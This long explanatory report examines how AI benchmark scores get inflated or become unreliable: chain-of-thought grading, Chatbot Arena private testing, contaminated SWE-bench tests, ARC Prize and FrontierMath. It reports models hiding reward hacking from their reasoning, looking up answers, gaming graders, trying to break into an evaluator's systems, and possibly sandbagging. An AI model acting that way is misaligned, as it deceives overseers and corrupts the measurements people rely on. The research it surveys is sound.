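CoT-Pass@*k* now adds little to the ordinary score, Pass@*k*. With 64 attempts, the average gap between them was 19.7 points for an older generation of small models but only 4.1 points for a newer one. The newer models may reason more soundly, but the smaller gap doesn't establish that, because the judge misses planted errors and the newer models produce so many right answers that the judge usually approves at least one.

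The judge's scores also obscured a problem with the test conditions. When the researchers gave the newer models more room to write, Pass@64 on a set of English competition problems rose from 40% to 96.7%, and CoT-Pass@64 rose by exactly the same amount.

Taşaltı and colleagues recommend two checks for anyone who publishes a metric of this kind. The first is to plant errors in several hundred solutions and report how the judge responds. The second is to report the judged score next to the plain one, at more than one token limit and with thinking mode both on and off. Both take few resources compared with a full evaluation. For arithmetic, puzzles and formal proofs, testers can avoid the problem by replacing the judge with a mechanical checker.

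### Answers without visible steps

Even a perfect grader can only grade what a model writes. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on December 2, 2026, reports that several properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Their work is about safety, particularly catching AI agents that do something harmful, but it also matters for grading reasoning.

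The institute measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

This is consistent with the theory that forward passes have a limit, which leaves open where that limit lies. But the limit has moved a long way. Contestants in AIME, the competition that supplied many of the problems in the CoT-Pass@*k* study, have three hours for 15 problems, or an average of 12 minutes each. A model like Astra may be able to solve many of these problems without writing anything down. Any working it does write out may be valid but have contributed little to the answer.

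OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines what makes models better at reasoning without writing. One source is better *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress at this stage by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The lower a model's perplexity, the better it reasons without writing. Some changes to the network's design also improve this ability. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, points to reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token. That would give it more sequential steps in a single pass.

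Developers are unlikely to give up lower perplexity, because it makes models better at most other things too. draganover asks all the leading companies to publish, as OpenAI has, how perplexity relates to the length of the tasks their models can do without written reasoning. This would also help testers see which problems a model is likely to need written steps to solve.

A model may also write down only some of its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their written reasoning contained, and took this as good news. By December, the UK institute had found that recent models were better at leaving something out when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

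The causes of control are less clear than the causes of reasoning without writing. In March, OpenAI found that control decreased quickly with more training after pretraining. Its November study found that control can increase with training on text from other models or with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. The newest models do not always have the most control. Cheng (2026) writes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any model current in October, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet.

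OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how much written reasoning reveals, but expects written reasoning to reveal less as models become more capable. Testers can allow for this by running each problem with and without written reasoning. If a model does much better with it, the steps probably help the model reach its answers and are worth grading as evidence of how it reasons, though they may still leave something out, as in the medical example. If the score is the same either way, grading the steps mainly measures how well the model explains its answers. Testers should also not give a model zero for sound reasoning just because it wrote none down, since that would penalise the models that need the fewest written steps.

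Grading the steps still helps find faults, such as the first wrong move in a long Tower of Hanoi solution. It can also expose a lucky guess or a shortcut like the crossed-out sixes. A developer that reports step grades should list them separately from the share of right answers and say who or what did the grading.

### Why developers should not train on the grade

If graders can find bad steps, a developer might want to penalise them in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) analyses what happened in a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on the model not to discuss *reward hacking* in its written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

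According to the passage Cheng quotes, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1). Anyone who judged the run by the written reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement.

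Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden. The model continued to mention hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the change. The evidence comes from a single small run, and larger models might respond differently. Still, the result is unsurprising, since leaving out a sentence is easier than learning to solve a problem honestly.

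The same could happen with a grade for sound reasoning. The judges in the CoT-Pass@*k* study mostly rewarded reasoning that agreed with the answer, so a model trained on their grades might learn to write convincing support for whatever answer it reached. Its grade would rise, and testers would lose one of their few ways of finding out how it reached its answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, among others, warns that written reasoning may be a fragile source of evidence and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI aims not to grade its models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning, but has accidentally done so with several released models.

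Some researchers don't think developers should leave the text alone. Nwadike and colleagues want developers to train models to be more faithful, and cite several methods that make the answer depend more on the steps. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that uses no judge and rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Suppose an observer who has seen only the question thinks the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, then becomes 90% sure of yes after reading the reasoning. The reasoning has supplied about half a *bit* of information, where a full bit would make the observer certain.

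The method helped with three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less revealing, and it also improved some models that had not been degraded. It uses no judge that a model could learn to please. But reasoning can be informative without being sound. For example, an observer can learn a lot from a line that only states the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also leaves open how well the gains survive further training or attempts at evasion. Until researchers know more, a developer that trains on written reasoning in any way should disclose this alongside its scores and grade the steps with a check that wasn't used in the training.

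## How scores have been inflated by optimising against the test

Training a model on the grade for its written reasoning is one way to raise a score without improving the ability behind it. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco recount in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that the economist Charles Goodhart noticed the general problem in monetary policy in 1975. *Goodhart's law* is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

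The law covers several mechanisms. Ulurmak and Kurban use a division into four by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Applied to AI tests, it looks roughly like this:

| Kind | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also chooses good luck | A developer tests many versions and publishes the best result |
| Extremal | The link between score and ability breaks down at the top of the scale | Only a model that has seen a faulty answer key can score 100% |
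| Causal | Something raises the score without affecting the ability | A model memorises the answers during training |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the measure | An agent tricks the program that grades it |

An inflated score looks the same whichever of these caused it, so Ulurmak and Kurban want evidence of the mechanism before anyone settles on an explanation.

### Publishing the best of 27

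A company can inflate a model's score through chance alone if it tests many versions and publishes only the highest result. Suppose it tests 27 versions that are all equally good. Each score is the same true value plus some random error, so the highest score is the one with the largest upward error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the published score will be about two standard errors too high on average.

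| Versions tested | Average inflation, in standard errors | Average inflation if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

A 95% margin of error covers about two standard errors on either side of the score. With 27 versions, the true score therefore falls outside the published margin about half the time, even though the company reported a real result and calculated the margin correctly.

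Real versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the best scorer will often give customers a better model. The company can still publish an unbiased score if it retests the winner on fresh questions and reports only the second result.

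### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from a real case. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the *Bradley–Terry model*. If two models have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that the first wins a vote is

1/(1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The site measures which answers people like, not how well models reason, but its scores have influenced press coverage and the AI industry.

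In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several unnamed versions at once without having to publish all the scores. Meta had 27 versions on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none.

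The researchers could not see the private scores, so they ran an experiment on the site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

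In its reply, Arena (the site's current name) denied favouring anyone. It had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. Arena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise.

That is true, but a company benefits from noise when it can keep the higher score and discard the lower one. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's response did not deal with this. He argued that letting companies choose among dozens of unpublished scores encourages them to game the system.

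Arena has the stronger argument about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures come from simulations, and Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. A rough calculation supports this. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 equal versions would gain about 14 points by chance. Even a gain of 11 points could move a model up two or three places on a crowded leaderboard, since four models fell within the 17 points between the identical copies.

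Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its model too rarely, and Arena was defending its reputation.

Arena promised to label a score "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Testing the winner again in this way is the right remedy, but the label applies only if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel. The table above shows that ten versions already produce about three-quarters as much inflation as 27. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

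Private testing also gives a company more of the site's prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the result is not evidence about the live site. The gain on the live site may well be different, but scores on the two are closely correlated, and a large gain on one test with little gain elsewhere is what we should expect from optimising against a test.

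### Two coding tests that lost their main supporter

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers remove bad tasks from an older test, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two problems, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

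Some of the benchmark's hidden tests reject correct repairs. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the instructions. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score about 84%.

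The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the instructions did not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows it remembered the setting from a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced details of the official fixes from short hints, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone.

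Memorised answers help most on the flawed tasks, because a model can't work out an unstated requirement. As scores rose, further gains depended more on having seen the answers. This could happen without anyone cheating, since the tasks come from public code that many developers use for training.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes its public set as 731 tasks in several programming languages. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after auditing this test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and a review by engineers found 249.

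The top model's score of 80.3% means about 587 successes, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 to 105 of its successes were on broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or found the answer somewhere.

Anthropic's lead on SWE-Bench Pro helped earn the company a high rating from PitchBook, so OpenAI had something to gain by discrediting the test. But The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which does not develop models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied past solutions.

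### Agents that look for the answer

The solutions were easy to copy because each SWE-Bench Pro task came with the software's full history, including the official fix. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve, a company that makes a competing test, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had each read the answer in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, while most other models ignored it.

Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports a larger figure from Cursor, which sells a coding tool. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved 63% of its successes by retrieving existing repairs. When Cursor deleted the history and cut off the internet, the score fell by 14 points. If the model originally scored about 80%, look-ups accounted for some 50 points, so it could apparently have solved most of the looked-up tasks itself. This suggests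 Hyrax is wrong to conclude that companies that chose a tool by this score had bought speed at looking things up.

NIST's AI centre, CAISI, searched its own records for similar behaviour. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman distinguish *solution contamination*, in which a model finds the answer during the test, from *grader gaming*, in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. In one example of solution contamination, GPT-5 was supposed to find a secret string by breaking into a practice system, but it copied the string from a competitor's account of the challenge that it found online. In an example of grader gaming, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server freeze by exploiting a particular flaw, but it flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding.

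In these records, models cheated successfully in 0.1% to 0.3% of runs on two public tests and 4.8% on an internal one. Hamin and Edelman treat these as minimum figures. Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that every model tried to guess a secret string at least once on one of the tests, and none guessed correctly.

Newer models still try to cheat. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it examined sometimes broke the rules of the institute's hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. The more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than the others, so the institute suspects that training methods matter more than ability. When a configuration error made one test impossible, a model ran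 code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems.

These are attempts to cheat, and the institute checks its published results by hand so that successful cheating doesn't inflate them. It uses the word "cheating" without implying intent to deceive. When asked afterwards, models often described what they had done as allowed.

Cheating can also leave a tester without a usable score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) reports a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. According to R&D World, leaving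 out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

None of the three rules for scoring runs in which the model cheated gives a fair result. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do, and counting it as a failure assumes the model could not have done the work honestly. Excluding these runs removes much of the evidence about the longest tasks.

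OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test scored them. METR reached this conclusion in its August 2026 investigation of the incident, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding and hacking tests, where a model has tools and can explore the system it runs on. A model that answers a written reasoning question without tools has far fewer ways to cheat, although it may still have memorised the answer. The risk of cheating grows as testers move from written questions to long tasks that require action.

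### When a score is too low

A test can also understate what a model can do. SWE-bench Verified did so whenever it rejected a correct fix, and METR's figure of 11.3 hours may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do on the tasks where it cheated.

A less obvious cause is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Gasser and colleagues say there is direct evidence that leading models can tell when they are being evaluated and for what purpose. A model that recognised a test of dangerous skills might perform badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The tester would then report less ability than the model has.

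A model can also score higher by recognising that it is being tested. In the task with the unstated setting, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the remark "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model added the setting, which an ordinary customer would not have needed, because it expected a grader to look for it.

Such a remark does not show how often recognition changes a result. Ulurmak and Kurban ask anyone making claims about test awareness to state the conditions, the number of cases and how they scored them. A tester could give a model the same problems in two forms, one worded like an exam and the other like a customer's request. If it got 80% right in one and 70% in the other, the wording would have affected the result, but the tester would still need to rule out causes other than recognition, such as one version being clearer. The model's unedited written reasoning, which METR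 had access to for GPT-5.6 Sol, can help explain such a gap.

### Deliberate gaming and accident

Some inflation is accidental. Gasser and colleagues note that OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that parts of several standard benchmarks had ended up in the training data by mistake. They also cite Volkswagen, which wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over, to show what a developer could do deliberately, but they present no evidence that an AI company has done it.

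The Llama 4 release falls somewhere between the two. Meta entered a different version in Chatbot Arena from the one it let people download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Meta responded that it experiments with all kinds of versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site did not forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". So Meta deliberately optimised for the test within the rules, but readers could easily assume the score belonged to the model they could download.

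A more serious rumour was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* traces the rumour to a supposed whistleblower, and Meta denied it. A high score cannot settle such a question, because outsiders cannot tell accidental contamination from deliberate contamination. A conflict of interest, such as OpenAI's funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, is a good reason to check a score, but it cannot settle the question either.

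The right remedy depends on the cause. Requiring developers to report how many versions they tested would help against selective publication, but it would not stop a model from reproducing a memorised public answer. Filtering the training data would help with memorisation, but not with an agent that finds the answer during the test. In every case, the published score is wrong, whatever the developer intended.

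### Do the rankings survive?

Benchmarks have been useful despite these problems. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt sets out the usual complaints, including Goodhart's law and researchers' tendency to fit their models to the test, but he argues that a ranking can remain informative even when the scores behind it do not.

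The best-known support comes from ImageNet, the image classification benchmark. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for it. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, so the old test was still a good way to choose a model.

Inflated scores still rank two models correctly as long as the real gap between them is larger than the difference in their inflation. Suppose model A would score 70% on unseen questions and model B 74%. If familiarity with the test adds eight points to both, they score 78% and 82%, and B still leads. If it adds eight points to A but only two to B, A leads by 78% to 76%.

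ImageNet came with a standard set of training images, so most researchers trained their models on much the same data. Language model developers choose their own data and often keep it secret, so outsiders can't assume that scores are inflated by similar amounts across models. GSM1k showed that inflation on school maths ranged from almost nothing to about eight points. Gaps smaller than that on the original test are weak evidence of which model is better.

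Rankings can also mislead because the gaps between models can be too small to show which is better. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant, even without accounting for private testing.

For the few larger leads, they calculated how many hidden versions a developer would have to have tested for the evidence to become unconvincing. For one third-place model, the threshold was three versions. Another lead, of about three standard errors, remained convincing under every adjustment they showed. These results depend on how similar the hidden versions are, which outsiders don't know, but the method at least makes the assumed similarity explicit.

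### Governing by scores

Developers have more reason to raise a score when investors, customers and regulators all rely on it. Gasser and colleagues argue that this makes oversight by measurement unstable. In what they call the measurement trap, developers organise their work around the tests, the scores gradually stop reflecting what regulators care about, and a replacement test starts the process again.

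An AI agent can look for loopholes during a test, but developers normally keep the model itself fixed, so it will not carry what it learned into the next test unless someone trains it on the results. The claim that AI models adapt to an evaluation while it is in progress, without human intervention, is therefore overstated, and evaluators have some time to change the questions.

The incentive also depends on the consequences of the score. A high score helps a developer attract customers, but if a high score on a test of dangerous abilities brings extra legal duties, the developer benefits from a low one and has less reason to draw out the model's full ability. A regulator would then need to guard against sandbagging and low-effort testing as well as inflated scores.

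Gasser and colleagues recommend using several separate measures instead of a combined score, which can hide a decline in one area behind a gain in another. They also recommend regular reviews of whether each measure still tracks what it should, and a *sunset clause* under which an evaluation framework expires unless someone validates it again. Judging by the coding tests, the expiry date would have to be early. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it, and withdrew its support for the replacement about five months after recommending it.

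## Trials of tests designed to resist optimisation

Both coding tests that OpenAI gave up on used public code, so a model could memorise the official fix or look it up during the test. Other test owners have tried to prevent this by hiding the questions, sealing off the computer that runs the test, replacing the questions often, or choosing unsolved problems.

| Design | What it prevents | Main cost |
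|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Training on the exact questions, as long as nobody leaks them | Outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes |
| Sealed computation | The developer seeing the questions, or the tester copying the model | Developer and tester both have to do extra security work |
| Questions held by a government | Developers seeing or choosing the questions | The government needs a steady supply of unpublished data |
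| Renewed or generated questions | Memorising the answers to old questions | Scores from different editions are hard to compare |
| Unsolved problems | Copying a known answer | Models have no common scale |

### ARC Prize's three sets of puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, a year before the games of ARC-AGI-3. Its tasks are puzzles with before-and-after grids, like those in ConceptARC. According to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, the benchmark has 1,000 public tasks for training and three more sets of 120 tasks each. Scores should be comparable across those three sets.

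Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test leading companies' models, which requires sending the tasks to outside servers. Only a few trusted parties can access the private set, and results on it decide the annual ARC Prize competition.

ARC Prize calls the set semi-private because it accepts that some of the tasks may leak over time. It requires model providers to agree not to retain data, and it keeps web search off because a search could reveal a task. But the risk grows with every company involved. Between June and November 2026, ARC Prize listed results for models from 14 developers. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the tasks, the chance of at least one leak would be 13% (1 − 0.99¹⁴).

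ARC Prize looks for signs of a leak by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Developers can train on the public tasks, so if semi-private scores start to approach public scores, models may have been exposed to the semi-private tasks too. This check works only while scores are well below the maximum. On the original ARC-AGI-1, ten of the listed entries score 98.5%, and at that level the gap between the sets would be tiny with or without a leak.

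Under a related rule for open-source systems submitted by outsiders, ARC Prize accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score only if the public and semi-private results are within three percentage points of each other. Sets of 120 tasks are too small to support such a strict limit. If a system has an 80% chance of solving any task in either set, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about five points (√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/120)), so chance alone would make it fail the check more than half the time. Matching the sets closely for difficulty would reduce the error, but probably not enough.

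ARC Prize also takes money from companies whose models it tests. When it set up an academic panel to oversee its testing, it announced that five AI labs had sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3. The panel, which includes Melanie Mitchell, whose six principles appeared earlier, reviews the general method but not individual results. Under ARC Prize's policy, sponsors get no special access to unpublished tasks and no say over when results are published.

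### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the rule against retaining data kept ARC Prize from publishing a result that many people wanted, the score of Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5. *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. A US export control directive forced Fable 5 offline three days after launch.

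ARC Prize had good reason to refuse. An exception for one company would have been unfair to those that had agreed to retain nothing, and a leak would have weakened the semi-private set as a test of everyone's models. But the refusal left buyers without a verified ARC score at launch for what was arguably the strongest public model. ARC Prize has since listed scores for Fable 5 of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but its table does not give the terms of the test.

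Besides retention, prompt screening was an obstacle to testing Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. Depending on the setup, the user got a refusal or an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

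Testers therefore had to decide whether to score Fable 5 alone or with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, reported both results. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. To account for the difference, Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered about 75 of the 198 questions.

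The lower figure is a poor measure of what Fable 5 knows, and the higher one includes answers from Opus 4.8, an older model. Artificial Analysis published a blended score in which Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks. That score is close to the performance a customer would get, but Anthropic could change it at any time by adjusting its screening, without changing the model.

### 91.25% on the private set

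The ARC Prize competition is better protected against leaks than tests of commercial models. Teams submit a complete system, which runs without an internet connection on limited hardware, so the private tasks never reach a company's servers. During the 2025 contest, ARC Prize showed teams their scores on the semi-private set, but it ran the private set only once, after the deadline. A team could try many versions and keep one that scored well by luck, but that luck would not carry over to the final score.

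The winning system in 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that contest. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had reached 91.25%. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%, the target for the grand prize. With 120 tasks, a score of 91.25% has a margin of error of about five points, so Chen is unlikely to have passed 85% by chance alone. All the winning solutions are open source.

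Frieder describes one such system, which was among the top entries, with 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It ran for 12 hours on four L4 graphics cards, hardware whose use in the 2025 contest ARC Prize valued at about $50. Several copies of an open Chinese model work separately on each puzzle. Each copy writes and tests a short program that might turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids. Another agent then inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers. To fit the model's 176 billion parameters onto the cards, Frieder removed some of its parts, stored many of the remaining numbers with three bits each, and retrained the model to recover some of the lost accuracy.

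Testing the programs is powerful because each puzzle already includes examples to check them against. A program that gets any example wrong must be wrong, but one that gets them all right may still fail on the new grid, as Gemini's rule did in ConceptARC.

Leaked answers are a very unlikely explanation for Chen's result. But teams knew the format of the hidden tasks and could prepare for it freely, because ARC Prize does not limit the computing or money spent on training a model before it enters. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score on the private set, though the model is too small to have much general knowledge. Its score suggests that a system can make considerable progress on ARC-AGI-2 by specialising in puzzles of this kind.

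Commercial systems raise the same doubt. In late 2025 the company Poetiq built software that guided GPT-5.2 to write, run and repair a program for each ARC task. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, an observer objected that the method might not transfer to practical work, and Poetiq replied that this solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was for general use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on similar games without seeing the hidden ones. Independent tests suggested smaller gains than the official score did.

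Someone who thinks of reasoning as the ability to learn a new rule from a few examples could reply that preparation is fair, since people practise for puzzles too. Each hidden task still has its own rule, and finding nine out of ten of them is impressive. But that result can't show whether the system would do equally well on other kinds of puzzle, so a tester would have to try it on some.

### FrontierMath and the company that paid for it

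ARC's puzzles are easy enough for ordinary people, so making a new one doesn't take rare expertise. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark required professional mathematicians to write hundreds of difficult problems and keep them unpublished. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. The benchmark has four tiers, with research-level problems in Tier 4.

OpenAI paid for 300 of the problems and owns them. A contract kept Epoch AI from disclosing this until around December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of just over 25% on the benchmark. No other model had exceeded 2%. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was funding their work, and Epoch AI later accepted that it should have been more open with them.

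The more serious concern was that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI responded by setting aside about 50 problems for which OpenAI would get only the questions. A model that had benefited from the solutions should do worse on these than on the rest.

This is a sensible remedy, but 50 problems can reveal only a large effect. If a model solves about 25% of the benchmark, the margin of error for the difference between its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the 250 others is about 13 points (1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250))). A model could gain several points from the solutions without anyone being able to tell. Access to the questions alone also helps, because a company could hire mathematicians to solve them or write similar problems for training.

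In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and got about 10%. The gap between this score and OpenAI's top figure could have ordinary explanations, though some readers took it as evidence that OpenAI had cheated. OpenAI had used much more computing for its top figure, and its announcement also included a lower score close to Epoch AI's. The public model was not identical to the one from December, and Epoch AI had used a newer, larger set of problems. Because of these differences, comparing the two scores can't show whether access to the solutions helped.

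Later results make the worry about access less important. In June 2026 Epoch AI ran the leading models with the same harness and the highest reasoning effort. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised Tier 4, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Fable 5 also scored 87% on the first three tiers. Anthropic had not paid for the benchmark and did not own the problems, so a developer didn't need OpenAI's privileges to get a high score.

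Secrecy could not stop the models from becoming good enough to solve the problems. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10%. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and had solved the last problem that no model had solved before, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after launching it. (The first and last of these scores come from different versions of Tier 4, but the revision can't account for a rise of more than 90 points.)

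A hidden benchmark can also measure the wrong thing, and outsiders are less likely to notice. OpenAI's engineers found broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them, but only a small group can read the tasks in FrontierMath or the private ARC set. The owner can reduce this problem by letting independent experts inspect a sample under a confidentiality agreement, or by publishing the whole set once models have saturated it. Neither step would make a test of mathematical answers measure reasoning in general.

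### The "double-blind" test of Gemini

ARC Prize's dispute with Anthropic arose because one side had to trust the other. If a tester sends questions to the developer's servers, the developer might keep them. If the developer sends its *weights* (the numbers that make up the model) to the tester, someone might steal them. On August 27, 2026, Google announced a trial of a third option, in which both sides put their secrets into a sealed computing environment that neither can look inside (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

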